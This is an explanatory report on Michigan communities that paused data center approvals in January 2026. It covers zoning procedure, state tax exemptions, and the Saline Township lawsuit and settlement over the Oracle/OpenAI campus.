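# Michigan's local data center moratoriums of January 2026: Northville, Saline, Oneida Township and Solon Township

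## Data centers, moratoriums and who decides on land use in Michigan

A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting, reviewing or approving applications for a type of land use. In January 2026 the city councils of Northville and Saline, in southeast Michigan, each halted data center approvals for 12 months, and the board of Oneida Township, near Lansing, did the same for six. In Solon Township, north of Grand Rapids, the planning commission voted on January 28 to recommend a 90-day moratorium. A planning commission can only advise on such a matter, so the vote did not put a moratorium into effect. On February 9 the elected township board voted 5 to 0 for a six-month moratorium instead, according to the township's minutes (Solon Township, 2026).

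### What a data center is, and why its size comes in megawatts

A data center is a building filled mainly with computers that store or process data, along with their power and cooling equipment. Websites, video streaming and the software of banks and hospitals all run on them. According to the University of Michigan's *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026), a guide for local officials, a small firm's data center may be no bigger than a closet, and data centers have operated in the state for some time with little public argument. The number in Michigan is uncertain. The guide cites a federal atlas that lists nine and local reporting that counted about 44. The difference probably comes from how broadly each source defined the term.

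Most data centers serve nearby customers or a particular business. *What is a Data Center?*, from SEMCOG, southeast Michigan's regional planning body, distinguishes centers that one company runs for itself, "colocation" centers whose operators rent space to several companies, and small "edge" centers close to their customers. Hyperscale data centers are very large. The University of Michigan guide puts the threshold at 5,000 servers and notes that the customers are usually in a national or multi-region market, not the host community. Generative AI has pushed developers toward the largest sites. One campus in Saline Township, which has a separate government from the City of Saline, was designed for 1.65 million square feet with room to grow to 2.2 million, which MSU Extension's *Data Center Resources* equates to roughly 38 football fields.

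A data center campus needs a large piece of land near a high-capacity transmission line and a fast fiber-optic cable, and near a water source if the operator plans to cool with water. These needs largely explain why developers approach farmers.

Floor area is a poor measure of a data center's scale. The University of Michigan guide classes buildings as hyperscale starting at 10,000 square feet, while a draft ordinance before Solon Township's planners in May 2026 allows a "small-scale" data center to be almost 20,000 square feet. A 15,000-square-foot building could be either, depending on how densely the owner packs it with machines. Electric power distinguishes the two much better. Nearly all the electricity a computer draws becomes heat, so a figure in megawatts (one megawatt is a million watts) indicates how much cooling the site will need, how much power the utility must deliver and, roughly,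 how much backup generation the owner will want.

Solon's draft, Solon Township's *An Ordinance to Amend the Zoning Ordinance of the Township of Solon* (2026), therefore sorts data centers mainly by power:

| Class in Solon Township's draft | Power needed to operate |
|---|---|
| Small-scale (and under 20,000 square feet) | Less than 5 MW |
| Medium-scale | 5 to 99 MW |
| Hyperscale | 100 MW or more |

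The Saline Township campus would need 1,400 megawatts, fourteen times the draft's threshold for a hyperscale data center. That is equal to more than 4 percent of the total capacity of Michigan's power plants, which was just over 32,000 megawatts in 2024, according to the University of Michigan guide.

### Who decides

Local governments in Michigan decide where a data center can go through zoning, a power they hold under the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act of 2006. At the state level, the Michigan Public Service Commission (MPSC) regulates investor-owned electric utilities and their rates, and the environment department regulates large water withdrawals. According to the University of Michigan guide, the MPSC cannot choose a data center's location or approve its construction.

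In a city, the elected council makes the final decision on zoning law, and in a township, the elected township board does. Oneida's board has a supervisor, a clerk, a treasurer and four trustees, according to the roll call in Oneida Township's *Regular Board Meeting* (2026), and Solon's has five members. An appointed planning commission studies zoning questions and makes recommendations to the council or board. Membership can overlap. Mark Hoskins, for example, voted for Solon's moratorium on both the commission and the board.

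Residents do not always know which body they are addressing. Solon Township's *Minutes* (2026) record that at the January 28 meeting a resident asked whether the commission would make the final decision, and the chair, Rick Sevey, answered that the township board would. The headline of FOX 17's *Solon Township Planning Commission approves 90-day moratorium on data centers* made the vote sound final, but the story explained that the recommendation would go to the board.

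Two documents guide these bodies. The master plan sets out a community's land use goals for decades ahead, including where it wants houses and industry and which farmland it hopes to keep. The zoning ordinance is the law that puts those goals into effect by dividing the land into districts and listing what owners may build in each. Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* explains that not every Michigan municipality has zoning, but state law requires those that do to have a master plan.

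Within a district, the ordinance usually divides land uses into two groups. Owners may build some uses "by right", which means that officials have limited discretion once a project meets the written standards. Others are special land uses, which are allowed only after a public hearing and case-by-case approval against written standards. The University of Michigan guide says that by-right treatment is very common for industry in industrial districts, and suggests that communities consider requiring special land use approval for larger industrial buildings, such as those over 15,000 square feet. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026) gives similar advice for hyperscale sites, because special land use review lets officials examine the impacts more closely and attach conditions suited to them.

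### A project on farmland, from first call to building permit

Suppose a developer wants to build a 300-megawatt data center on 400 acres of farmland. The township's ordinance zones the land as agricultural and allows large data centers only in the industrial district, as a special land use.

The developer starts by negotiating with farmers for the land and asking the electric utility whether it could supply the site. Neither step requires a township vote, and officials may not hear about them. Oneida Township's supervisor, Rick Jones, said in FOX 47 News' *Oneida Township puts 6-month hold on data center projects to craft guidelines* that he learned of developers' interest when a farmer came in and told the township about an offer.

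The applicant next asks to rezone the 400 acres from agricultural to industrial. The planning commission studies the request against the master plan, holds a hearing and makes a recommendation. In a township, the county's planning commission may also make one. WHMI's *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Howell Township* reported that the township and county commissions both recommended denying a data center proposal in Howell Township, northwest of Detroit. The township board still had the decision, and an applicant who lost there would have to wait a year before trying again. Rezoning is usually the best opportunity for opponents of a project, because the board is deciding what the law for that land should be, whereas later it will be applying existing law.

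If the board approves the rezoning, the developer applies for special land use approval. Officials hold another public hearing, but they now consider only whether the project meets the standards in the ordinance. They can impose conditions, such as limits on the hours when the owner may test the backup generators. According to the University of Michigan guide, those conditions must be reasonable and should rest on facts.

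The developer also submits a site plan that shows and describes the buildings, equipment, drainage and other features in detail. The township checks this plan against the ordinance, and some communities review it together with the special land use application. The remaining requirements are state environmental permits, a contract with the utility and building permits.

A moratorium stops this project at the rezoning application. Under Saline's resolution, which is typical, the city may not accept, consider or approve a data center application during the year, according to The Sun Times News' *City of Saline Passes Temporary Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The developer can still negotiate with farmers and talk to the utility. Meanwhile, the planning commission and staff are supposed to write the missing rules, which then need public hearings and a vote of the elected body, like any other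 zoning change.

Communities have differed on how to handle applications that are pending when a moratorium begins. Caledonia Township, in Kent County, ordered its staff and officials not to review new or existing applications, according to FOX 17's *Caledonia Township puts 6-month pause on data center development*. Howell Township's board scheduled a public hearing on a pending rezoning in the same motion that enacted its moratorium. Moratoriums generally do not affect projects that already have approval. City officials in Saline confirmed that such projects would be exempt there, Saline Summit's *Saline City Council Enacts One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers* reported. In Lyon Township, a Detroit-area community, residents won a 180-day moratorium in May 2026, but it came too late to affect a 1.8-million-square-foot campus that had already been approved.

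### Why a gap in the ordinance worries officials

The imaginary township's ordinance covered data centers. Northville, Saline and Solon all cited a lack of such rules as a reason to pause. The Saline Post (2026) reported that Saline's community development director, Chris Atkin, told the council that the city's ordinance had nothing directly related to data centers. Solon's attorney told the planning commission much the same about "large hyper data centers" and called the gap an issue.

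Many ordinances prohibit any use they don't mention, but relying on this to keep out data centers has two weaknesses. First, Michigan law restricts exclusionary zoning, which totally shuts out a lawful land use despite a demonstrated need for it, and a developer could argue that an ordinance with no place for data centers does this. Second, an older phrase in the ordinance may cover data centers by accident. Solon's neighborhood commercial district permits "data processing" in the same list as photocopying, secretarial services and pest control. The phrase was presumably meant for an office with a few machines, but it has no size limit, and the May 2026 draft adds a clause to exclude data centers from it. Wixom, a city in Oakland County, permits "data processing and other computer-related services" in certain districts, and the council cited this at the start of its own moratorium, City of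 Wixom's *Data Center Moratorium Authorizing Resolution 2026-06* (2026).

A developer who can rely on wording like that may not need rezoning, in which case the elected body loses its strongest vote. The same is true where a community already permits the project as an industrial use. Lyon Township's large project went ahead on such land, according to WHMI's *As AI Expands, Data Centers Spark Debate In Rural Michigan*. Where a community lacks clear wording, each side can make a plausible case, and a judge may have to decide. Northville's community development director, Justin Quagliata, raised this concern with his council, saying that the city's ordinance does not directly address or define the largest data centers, which could lead to legal disputes, according to The Eagle's *Northville approves moratorium on data center construction* (2026).

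Even where everyone agrees on the location, the ordinance may lack standards for the project. Tree-screening rules, for instance, often do not apply in industrial districts, because the people who drew those districts did not expect them to border houses. According to the University of Michigan guide, Michigan has seen little industrial building on open land in the past three decades, so few communities have had reason to revisit their rules. In *Zoning for Data Centers*, a planners' memorandum to Springfield Township, Upfal and Osborn (2025) judged most Michigan communities unprepared.

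A council can fix all of this without a moratorium by amending its ordinance, which it can do at any time. Sarah Mills, who co-wrote the University of Michigan guide, told WKAR (2026) that communities had merely reacted to battery factories a couple of years earlier and were now doing the same with data centers. But amendments take months of drafting and hearings, and without a moratorium, an application that arrives in the meantime may come up for decision before the new rules are in force.

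### The four communities

All four communities have fewer than 10,000 residents. Northville and Saline are built-up cities with little room for a hyperscale campus, while Oneida and Solon are townships with a lot of farmland.

Solon Township is on the northern edge of Kent County, along US-131, and its residents have Cedar Springs addresses. The minutes of the board's January 12 meeting include the township's description of itself, which a resident read aloud (Solon Township, 2026). It mentions lakes and streams, a state game area, a "rich agricultural heritage" and a "charming rural character" that had survived the arrival of new homes and businesses. A different Solon Township, farther north in Leelanau County, was not involved in these events.

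Oneida Charter Township is in Eaton County, west of Lansing. Oneida Township's *Regular Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) list a Grand Ledge address for the township hall, but Grand Ledge is a city with its own government. Oneida had no data center when its board voted.

Northville is a compact suburb northwest of Detroit, on the line between Wayne and Oakland counties. Its council had no pending application either, according to WXYZ's *Northville City Council unanimously approves 12-month data center moratorium* (2026). The council's vote does not bind the much larger Northville Township next door, since a Michigan city is legally separate from the townships around it.

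The same boundary matters more in Saline, a city in Washtenaw County south of Ann Arbor. Mayor Brian Marl told the council that no parcel in the city was big enough for the data center planned in Saline Township. The city council has no vote on the use of that land, because the township board controls the zoning ordinance there.

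## 2025: Saline Township's lawsuit and the first Michigan pauses

The Saline Township project came before township officials in the summer of 2025, a few months after Michigan began offering new tax exemptions to large data centers. Public Act 181 of 2024 created the use tax exemption and Public Act 207 of 2024 created the sales tax exemption, according to the Michigan Strategic Fund's *Enterprise Data Center Sales and Use Tax Exemption Guidelines*. The exemptions waive the 6 percent tax on construction materials and equipment for what the law calls an enterprise data center. The Michigan Economic Development Corporation's *Enterprise Data Center Sales & Use Tax Exemption* states that both took effect in April 2025. Supporters had pointed to other states' efforts to attract the industry, according to the Michigan Legislature's analysis of the bills, *Use & Sales Tax; Enterprise Data Center*.

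A company must first obtain a certificate from the Michigan Strategic Fund, a state economic development body. The Michigan Legislature's *General Sales Tax Act* sets these main conditions:

- The company invests at least $250 million.
- It creates at least 30 jobs that pay 150 percent or more of the regional median wage, and keeps them until the exemption ends.
- It obtains clean energy equal to 90 percent of the site's forecast electricity use.
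- The site uses municipal water, from a system with capacity to spare.
- The site earns a green building certification within three years of opening.
- The company accepts no property tax break unless the affected local governments approve it by resolution.
- It does not buy power at a rate that makes residential customers subsidize the site.

The exemption lasts through 2050, or through 2065 on the site of a former power plant or on land in a brownfield redevelopment plan. The fund can issue certificates until the end of 2029 and may give a company up to six years to meet the conditions. If the fund revokes a certificate within ten years, the company owes all the tax it avoided, with interest. After ten years, the fund may accept as little as half.

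Michigan's Senate Fiscal Agency estimated that the exemptions could cost more than $90 million in state and local revenue through 2065, according to Bridge Michigan (House, 2024). At a 6 percent rate, $90 million is the tax on $1.5 billion of purchases. The Saline Township campus alone now has a stated value of $43 billion, so the estimate will be far too low if even one project of that size qualifies. The Saline Township campus itself may not qualify, because the law requires municipal water and the campus is to have its own well.

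### Saline Township refuses, and the developer sues

Related Digital, a data center developer that the real estate firm Related Companies launched in 2025, asked Saline Township to rezone farmland north of Michigan Avenue from agricultural to industrial. Several 345-kilovolt transmission lines with unused capacity cross the property. The developer later said in court papers that the lines were probably the site's most important feature.

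The township board took up the request on August 13, 2025, at a three-hour meeting where most speakers objected. *Saline Township Board Delays Related Digital Data Center Rezoning Decision to September* (Sheldon, 2025) reports that they worried about traffic on Michigan Avenue, the aquifer that supplies nearby homes, electricity bills, noise and lighting, and that many doubted the promised revenue or did not trust the company. Trustee Dean Marion said that a rezoning ordinarily takes three to six months and that the developer wanted this one in thirty days. Treasurer Jennifer Zink feared that the project would be nearly impossible to stop once the board rezoned the land. The board voted 4–0 to postpone the decision. Supervisor Jim Marion abstained on legal advice because another data center developer had contacted him.

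On September 10 the board heard from 24 more residents, most of them opposed, and then voted 4 to 1 to deny the rezoning, Sheldon reported in *Saline Township Board Denies Rezoning Request for Data Center*. Zink said that the project conflicted with the master plan and that the fire department and emergency services were not ready for it. She also argued that demand for data centers was regional and that the township had no specific need for one.

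Related Digital's affiliate and the landowners sued two days later in Washtenaw County Circuit Court. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that they wanted an injunction to keep the township from interfering with the project. The complaint had three counts: exclusionary zoning, a request that the court declare the refusal unlawful, and a violation of due process. The exclusionary zoning count was the most dangerous for the township because its ordinance had an industrial district, I-1, but no land was in it, and the master plan's future land use map set none aside. The developer's attorneys called the district "mere window dressing", according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*.

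The township's attorneys explained the case to an overflow crowd on September 24. David Landry, who would have defended the township in court, said that the plaintiffs had offered evidence of a lawful use and a demonstrated need. The Sun Times News (2025) reported that a court could look for that need in the surrounding area, perhaps all of Washtenaw County. If it did, Zink's point about regional demand would have helped the developer. The other attorney, Fred Lucas, warned that the plaintiffs might add a claim for money damages. He said a court had recently ordered a northern Michigan township to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, but called such an outcome rare.

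A week later, on October 1, the board and planning commission met privately with the attorneys for more than two hours. The board then voted 4 to 1 to settle, with some changes to the developer's proposal, and waited for the developer's reply, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. Jim Marion cast the only vote against.

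### The consent judgment

Judge Julia Owdziej signed the settlement, and the court entered it as a consent judgment on October 15, 2025. It allows a data center as the only main use of the site. The developer must follow a site plan dated August 14, 2025, and may not expand beyond it.

About 200 acres of the property must remain farmland, open space or wetland, including 47.5 acres of wetland under a permanent conservation easement. Buildings and parking lots must stand at least 75 feet from the property line. The developer may not use evaporative cooling, which uses a lot of water. Sheldon's *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward* lists the remaining water uses as restrooms, landscaping, humidity control, fire protection and maintenance. The campus will have its own well and sewage treatment, and the developer must monitor the aquifer for decline, according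 to Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed*. Noise may not exceed 55 decibels at the property line. A fund of $5 million to $10 million, which the parties review every five years, is to pay for removing the buildings if the data center closes.

The developer's one-time payments total $14 million: $8 million for area fire departments, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community investment fund, according to Planet Detroit (2025). Related Digital also forecast at least $1.6 million a year in tax revenue for the township through 2039 and $8 million a year for area schools. Township officials cautioned that most of the school money would pass through the state's funding formula rather than go directly into local school budgets.

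Published figures for the size of the project vary. Related Companies' *OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announce Stargate data center site in Michigan* (2025) and a later release from Oracle (2026), the tenant, agree on a 250-acre campus with three single-story buildings of 550,000 square feet each, or 1.65 million square feet. ClickOnDetroit (2026) reported 2.2 million square feet, which would require a fourth building of the same size, but the companies have announced only three. News reports put the whole property at either 525 or 575 acres. The companies promise to preserve more than 750 acres, which is more than the entire property. They are probably counting 476 acres that Related Digital owns in neighboring Bridgewater Township and has agreed in writing not to develop.

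### Why the board settled, and what its critics answered

Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils". He said the township had a weak defense against an exclusionary zoning claim because it had no industrial land, and that if it lost, the data center would be built anyway, without the settlement's limits on water, noise and expansion. He also hoped that having an industrial site would weaken any similar claim by the next developer.

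Residents were furious at the board's meeting on November 12. One woman asked why the board had not let the developer leave, as it had reportedly threatened to do if the township did not sign by October 14. Several board members replied that the landowners would still have sued, according to The Saline Post's *Embattled Saline Township Board on the Data Center*. Zink said the company had earlier promised to walk away if the board voted no. "We voted no. They sued us," she said. When another resident asked about a referendum, Lucas explained that voters can use one to overturn a rezoning, but not a consent judgment.

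Jim Marion would have risked losing in court. Resident Tim Bruneau thought the board should have fought or asked for much more money, and said the attorneys had frightened it with the $50 million case. He also said the water restrictions could increase electricity use, since cooling systems that use less water generally need more power.

Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, asked the court to let her into the case, arguing that the board had violated the state's Open Meetings Act by agreeing to the settlement in secret. The township replied that the board had voted in public and that a clerical error in the minutes made it look otherwise, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. The Saline Post's account of October 1 supports the township, because it places the vote after the closed session. Judge Owdziej denied Haushalter's request on February 20, 2026 (WEMU, *Lawsuit aimed at stopping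 Saline Township data center rejected*, 2026). According to Planet Detroit, the judge denied it because the case was closed and the request had come months too late.

### From the announcement to construction

During the rezoning dispute, Related Digital described its tenant only as a large American public company. On October 30, two weeks after the consent judgment, it named Oracle as the tenant and OpenAI as Oracle's customer. The campus, which the companies call The Barn, is part of Stargate, a program to build computing capacity for OpenAI. State regulators approved the project's power contracts in December. Writing for Oracle in *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan*, Pitcock (2025) said construction would now move quickly.

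On January 14, 2026, the board rezoned the site to industrial, believing the court had ordered this. Later that month it voted 5 to 0 to reverse the rezoning. Landry explained that a court cannot order a township how to zone land, and that the consent judgment allowed the project under either zoning. The reversal means the land will still be zoned for farming if the data center ever closes. It also left opponents with no rezoning to put to a referendum, The Sun Times News reported. But it removed the industrial site that Lucas had hoped would protect the township from further lawsuits, and the board asked its planning commission to study where future industry might go.

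Work on the property began on February 6, 2026, according to Oracle's application for a property tax break. In April Related Digital (2026) announced financing for what it then called a $16 billion project. By June 1 all three buildings were under construction, and the first was nearly finished. In late September Oracle officials still described the campus's operation in the future tense, according to WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026).

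The property tax break reopened the argument about the settlement. In a WXYZ story, Lucas reminded residents that the consent judgment requires the township to support a 12-year abatement that halves the project's property tax. The parties agreed to this when the project was valued at $4.8 billion, but by July 2026 its value was $43 billion. Gardner (2026), in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask*, described the resulting break, worth $147 million a year, as apparently the largest local tax abatement in the state's history.

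On July 14 the board approved the abatement for only the first $4.8 billion as a compromise. This cap would have reduced the abatement's value to less than $20 million a year, according to Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026). Three days later, before a mostly hostile crowd, the trustees unanimously granted the full amount. WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026) reported that Landry had advised them the consent judgment required it. The township risked damages and legal costs if it kept the cap, according to Planet Detroit (2026).

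These numbers partly support Bruneau's complaint that the township had asked for too little. The $14 million in one-time payments equals about five weeks of the tax break. In October 2025, though, the board was negotiating over a project with a stated value one-ninth as large. Oracle says Saline Township will receive almost half of the project's tax revenue, but township documents obtained by Bridge Michigan show a very different split. With the full abatement, the project would still pay an average of $147 million a year. Of that, $105 million would go to state and local education and $27 million to the county, leaving about $15 million for all other recipients, including the township.

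In August Haushalter and attorney Ellis Boal asked the State Tax Commission to reject the abatement. They argued that the township had never held the public hearing required before it creates an industrial development district, and that it was too late to start over because construction had begun more than six months earlier, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026).

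### Howell Township

In Howell Township, a developer wanted to build a $1 billion data center on 1,077 acres, most of it farmland. Officials began meeting about the project in April 2025 under the name "Project Splitrock", five months before the public heard of it, and several signed nondisclosure agreements. Treasurer Jonathan Hohenstein and Clerk Sue Daus said the developer had promised to share confidential information but never did, so the agreements were later withdrawn. They could not say when the agreements were withdrawn, according to The Livingston Post's *Multiple Howell Township officials signed NDAs with data center developer* (2025).

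Breanne Green, an opponent, obtained hundreds of pages of township emails under the state's freedom of information law and gave them to Planet Detroit. In one, the deputy supervisor, Brent Kilpela, compared the project to winning the lottery. In another, one of the landowners, Ryan Van Gilder, warned officials not to postpone a planning commission meeting set for September 23. He wrote "you guys are dead" if they did, because the electric utility, DTE Energy, would turn to the next customer. He sent the email from a bus tour of Ohio data centers, which DTE had helped organize. Kilpela later said the deadline might have been a scare tactic.

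The township announced the September 23 meeting in a newspaper 15 days ahead and wrote to property owners within 300 feet of the site. Hohenstein said this was the normal procedure and met every legal requirement. Cory Alchin, an opposition organizer, thought the legal minimum was not enough for the biggest zoning change in the township's history. The township and county planning commissions both recommended against the rezoning.

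On November 20, almost 60 people spoke at a standing-room-only township board meeting in a high school auditorium. Trustee Bob Wilson had already confirmed that Meta was behind the project. The board unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium, and trustee Matthew Counts cited the state's new tax incentives as a reason the township needed time to study its zoning, WHMI reported.

The moratorium did not give residents what most of them had asked for, because the board could still approve the pending rezoning. Green said it applied only to site plans. Another trustee moved to extend it to rezonings, but nobody seconded the motion, she told Solis and King. Hohenstein defended holding a separate hearing on the rezoning in December, saying it was fair to both sides because the community and the applicant would each get an answer.

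The developer withdrew its application that month, according to *Michigan Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory. The moratorium is unlikely to have been the main cause, since it still allowed the rezoning to proceed and would at most have delayed the later stages. But the developer also faced strong public opposition and two recommendations to deny the project.

### Other pauses before January 2026

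At least seven other townships had adopted moratoriums by the end of 2025. The table follows the inventory's entries.

| Township | Adopted | Length | Proposal in hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | June 24 | 1 year | None listed |
| Manchester | October 14 | 2 years, or until new rules pass | None listed |
| Pittsfield | November 20 | 6 months | No |
| Tyrone | December 2 | 6 months | None listed |
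| Green | December 9 | 1 year | None publicly known |
| Springfield | December 11 | 180 days | No application, but a developer was interested |
| Dundee | By December | Not given | Yes, on about 350 acres |

Clark Township, in the Upper Peninsula, acted after a dispute over noise from a bitcoin mine in nearby Dafter Township. Bitcoin mines, like data centers, are full of computers that need constant cooling. Pittsfield Township wanted to update its zoning before anyone applied.

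Springfield Township, in northern Oakland County, had an ordinance that treated data centers much like professional offices. On December 8, its planning consultants warned that the township was unprepared for them, and the board adopted a moratorium on December 11. On December 15, the supervisor and two other officials met representatives of a developer interested in 84 acres, with room for two or three buildings of 250,000 square feet each, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Township Passes Temporary Data Center Moratorium*. The supervisor told them that the township had no municipal water or sewer service and that neighboring Independence Township's system might not have enough capacity for a data center.

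## January 2026: Northville and Saline pause for 12 months

Northville's city council halted data center approvals about four weeks after Springfield Township's board did, and Saline's council followed on January 12. Neither city had an application for a data center.

| | Northville | City of Saline |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Probably January 6 | January 12 |
| Vote | Unanimous | Unanimous |
| Legal form | Listed as an ordinance, without a number | Resolution |
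| Length | 12 months | 12 months, unless the council lifts it sooner |
| What stops | Review of data center applications | Accepting, considering or approving data center applications |
| Work ordered | Staff review the zoning ordinance and recommend amendments | Staff and the planning commission study the issue, and staff propose a plan for amending city law |

### Northville

WKAR's *Michigan Data Center Tracker* (2026) dates Northville's vote to January 6, while *Michigan Moratoria* gives January 7 without a source. January 7 is probably wrong, because WXYZ's story about the vote has images from the evening of January 6. *Michigan Moratoria* is also the only one of these sources to call the measure an ordinance. The difference could matter if a developer sued, since a court may not give a resolution the same weight as an ordinance.

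The scope is also a little unclear, because WXYZ described a moratorium on data centers "and similar industrial facilities", while The Eagle mentioned only data centers. Both say the moratorium is meant to give the city time to review its zoning. Staff will recommend amendments to the planning commission, and the council will then vote on them.

Justin Quagliata, the community development director, told WXYZ that the council had watched what was happening in surrounding communities and did not want to wait for an application. He told the council that other communities were trying to regulate data centers after the fact. Nearby, residents were protesting a hyperscale project in Lyon Township, and the developer Panattoni had proposed a data center on about 280 acres in Van Buren Township. Quagliata also cited the gap in Northville's zoning ordinance.

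Mayor Brian Turnbull said he did not want the area's four rivers "sucked down" to cool computers. The city could address much of this concern by restricting evaporative cooling, as Saline Township's consent judgment does.

Council member Andrew Krenz wanted the new rules to define a data center by its infrastructure, so that a company could not get one approved by calling it something the city already permits. The "data processing" wording in the ordinances of Solon Township and the City of Wixom could allow this. So could the rules in the Village of New Haven, in Macomb County. The village's *Data Center Moratorium* (2026) acknowledges that it allows office buildings for data processing by right in one district, with no standards specific to data centers. A definition based on electrical load and cooling equipment would cover a data center whatever the applicant called it. Solon Township's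 draft partly takes this approach by setting thresholds in megawatts.

The residents WXYZ interviewed were pleased. Shauna Parzuchowski, who also owns a business in Northville, said the idea of a data center in town made her "a little nervous". Orin Mazzoni, who owns a jewelry store, credited the council with not rushing. Frank Gonda was more critical of the developers, saying that "the speed, the urgency and the lack of transparency" around data center proposals were informative in themselves. He did not name a project, but Howell Township's nondisclosure agreements and the pressure there to keep a September meeting date fit his description. Three interviews are weak evidence of citywide opinion, and Quagliata expected the subject to draw a lot more comment.

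WXYZ also incorrectly reported that Northville was the first community in southeast Michigan to act before any proposal emerged. Pittsfield, Manchester and Tyrone Townships had adopted moratoriums in 2025 with no known proposal. Pittsfield, in Washtenaw County, acted on November 18 according to WKAR, or November 20 according to the inventory. Springfield Township is a weaker counterexample because its board may already have known of a developer's interest when it voted.

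Armada Township, in Macomb County, probably also acted before Northville. Its board voted on January 14, but the title of its *Resolution to Extend a One Hundred Eighty Day (180) Moratorium* (2026) implies that a moratorium was already in place. All of these communities are townships, so Northville may have been the first city in the region to adopt a moratorium. Taylor, another Detroit suburb, could have acted earlier, because WKAR dates its moratorium only to January.

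### Saline

Saline's council adopted its resolution on a motion by Jenn Harmount, seconded by Nicole Rice, according to The Saline Post (2026). Chris Atkin, the community development director, cited the gap in the city's zoning ordinance and the number of data centers "popping up" across the state as reasons. He had also talked with officials in other communities that were enacting moratoriums.

The resolution directs staff to study "the relevant state of the law" and to propose a plan for amending the zoning ordinance, the city's wider code of ordinances or both, The Sun Times News reported. The wider code gives the city more options because some useful rules, such as conditions for connecting to city water, may not belong in zoning. Staff must also research how other municipalities regulate data centers, according to Saline Summit. The planning commission would take part in the study, Meerschaert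 (2026) reported in *Saline City Council expected to pass data center moratorium*.

City Manager Dan Swallow aimed to go beyond a plan for amendments and bring forward ordinance language within the year. Even if staff meet that goal, the amendments will still need public hearings and a council vote, so the moratorium could expire before the new rules take effect. Swallow said the city could in theory extend the moratorium, but would have to show progress toward adopting regulations. Springfield Township's condition is looser, since its board may extend the moratorium there if it believes the work needs more time, according to Government Technology.

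Council member Jim Dell'Orco said that, given what Saline Township had experienced, the moratorium was a wise way for the city to protect itself from overdevelopment. Mayor Brian Marl had first discussed the issue with Atkin in October or November 2025, around the time of the township's consent judgment.

Marl gave another reason for the pause. He said that in 2025 the city received calls from Fortune 100 companies, which he did not name, that were interested in developing large parcels next to the city. They would then have sought annexation and the use of city utilities. On the day of the vote, he told Meerschaert that nothing had come of the conversations so far.

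The weakest part of Saline's action may be its legal preparation. Atkin told the council that the city attorney had not reviewed the resolution and that its text was based on other communities' moratoriums. He still assured members that it would be enforceable if a data center company sued, Saline Summit reported. That assurance would have been more convincing from the attorney. Copying also risks spreading a flaw in one community's resolution to others.

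By May the planning commission was considering firmer language on how the city declares moratoriums and how long they last, according to WEMU's *City of Saline officials consider strengthening moratorium language* (2026). Dean Girbach, a council member who serves on the commission, said the firmer language would better protect the city from legal challenges and help it respond if the state tried to override local decisions. He also wanted the city to be able to say "Thanks, but no thanks" to a project the community did not want.

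A permanent refusal would be harder to defend than a pause. In Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026), Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association said it is a common misconception that a municipality can "ban data centers." The restriction on exclusionary zoning applies only where suitable land exists, so Saline should find it much easier to refuse a hyperscale campus inside the city than a data center that would fit on an ordinary industrial lot.

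### What a moratorium can protect in a city without large parcels

Like Saline, the Detroit suburb of Sterling Heights is a built-up city without room for a hyperscale campus. City planner Jake Parcell told the council that Sterling Heights was not a good candidate because it did not have 200 or more acres to develop, WXYZ (2026) reported. The council still adopted a one-year moratorium on February 3, according to *Sterling Heights puts pause on data centers* (Winkelman, 2026). Parcell said that proposals were getting closer and that crowds at hearings elsewhere had convinced him of the public's concern.

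Smaller data centers can fit in places like these. Oakland University, north of Detroit, plans a 26-megawatt data center on a parking lot beside a DTE substation, Planet Detroit reported in January 2026. It would replace the university's existing data center and rent space to commercial tenants. University officials call it an "edge" facility to distinguish it from a hyperscale one. Solstice Data has proposed another 26-megawatt center in Allen Park, a Detroit suburb, as part of a planned cluster in the region. Allen Park residents worry about their electric rates.

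A 26-megawatt data center would need less than 2 percent of the power that the Saline Township campus would. It would still use as much electricity as about 20,000 homes, based on WKAR's comparison of the campus's demand to that of about 1.1 million homes. Northville and Saline each have fewer than half that many residents. Solon Township's draft would class such a facility as medium-scale. In a compact city, it could also be much closer to houses than a campus on farmland, so rules on noise and backup generators might matter more.

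Dell'Orco suggested that some businesses that support data centers, such as battery storage, construction and alternative energy companies, might want space in local industrial parks. He said the city should consider how they would affect residents. But Saline's moratorium applies to data centers, so a battery storage company could presumably still apply during the year. If the council wants rules for these businesses, it will have to add them to the zoning work.

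Annexation is a more direct concern. A township zones the land next to Saline until the city annexes it, and then the city council normally takes control. The moratorium would then presumably block a data center application there for the rest of the year, so companies could not expect quick approval by joining the city. This protection is limited because a company can stay outside the city and ask the township for permission.

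A company might prefer annexation because it wants city water, which Michigan's newer tax exemptions for data centers require. That gives a city some bargaining power over a site beyond its borders and a reason to check what its water system can supply. Under state law, a public water system must keep enough capacity for its existing customers, according to the University of Michigan guide. Saginaw's council adopted a six-month moratorium in the same month as Saline. City Manager Tim Morales was concerned about the municipal water system, which serves 170,000 customers across the region, Planet Detroit reported.

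A zoning moratorium may not determine who can connect to city water, since a customer may be outside the city's zoning jurisdiction. In April 2026, the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority, which serves several communities east of Saline, adopted a 12-month moratorium on supplying water to data centers, as Ypsilanti Township had requested. According to Michigan Public (2026), the authority's service area includes the site of a $1 billion data center proposed in Augusta Township, which could use 1 million gallons of water a day. It also includes a $1.2 billion computing facility planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ypsilanti Township's board opposes that project but has little power to stop it through zoning, because the university is exempt as a public institution.

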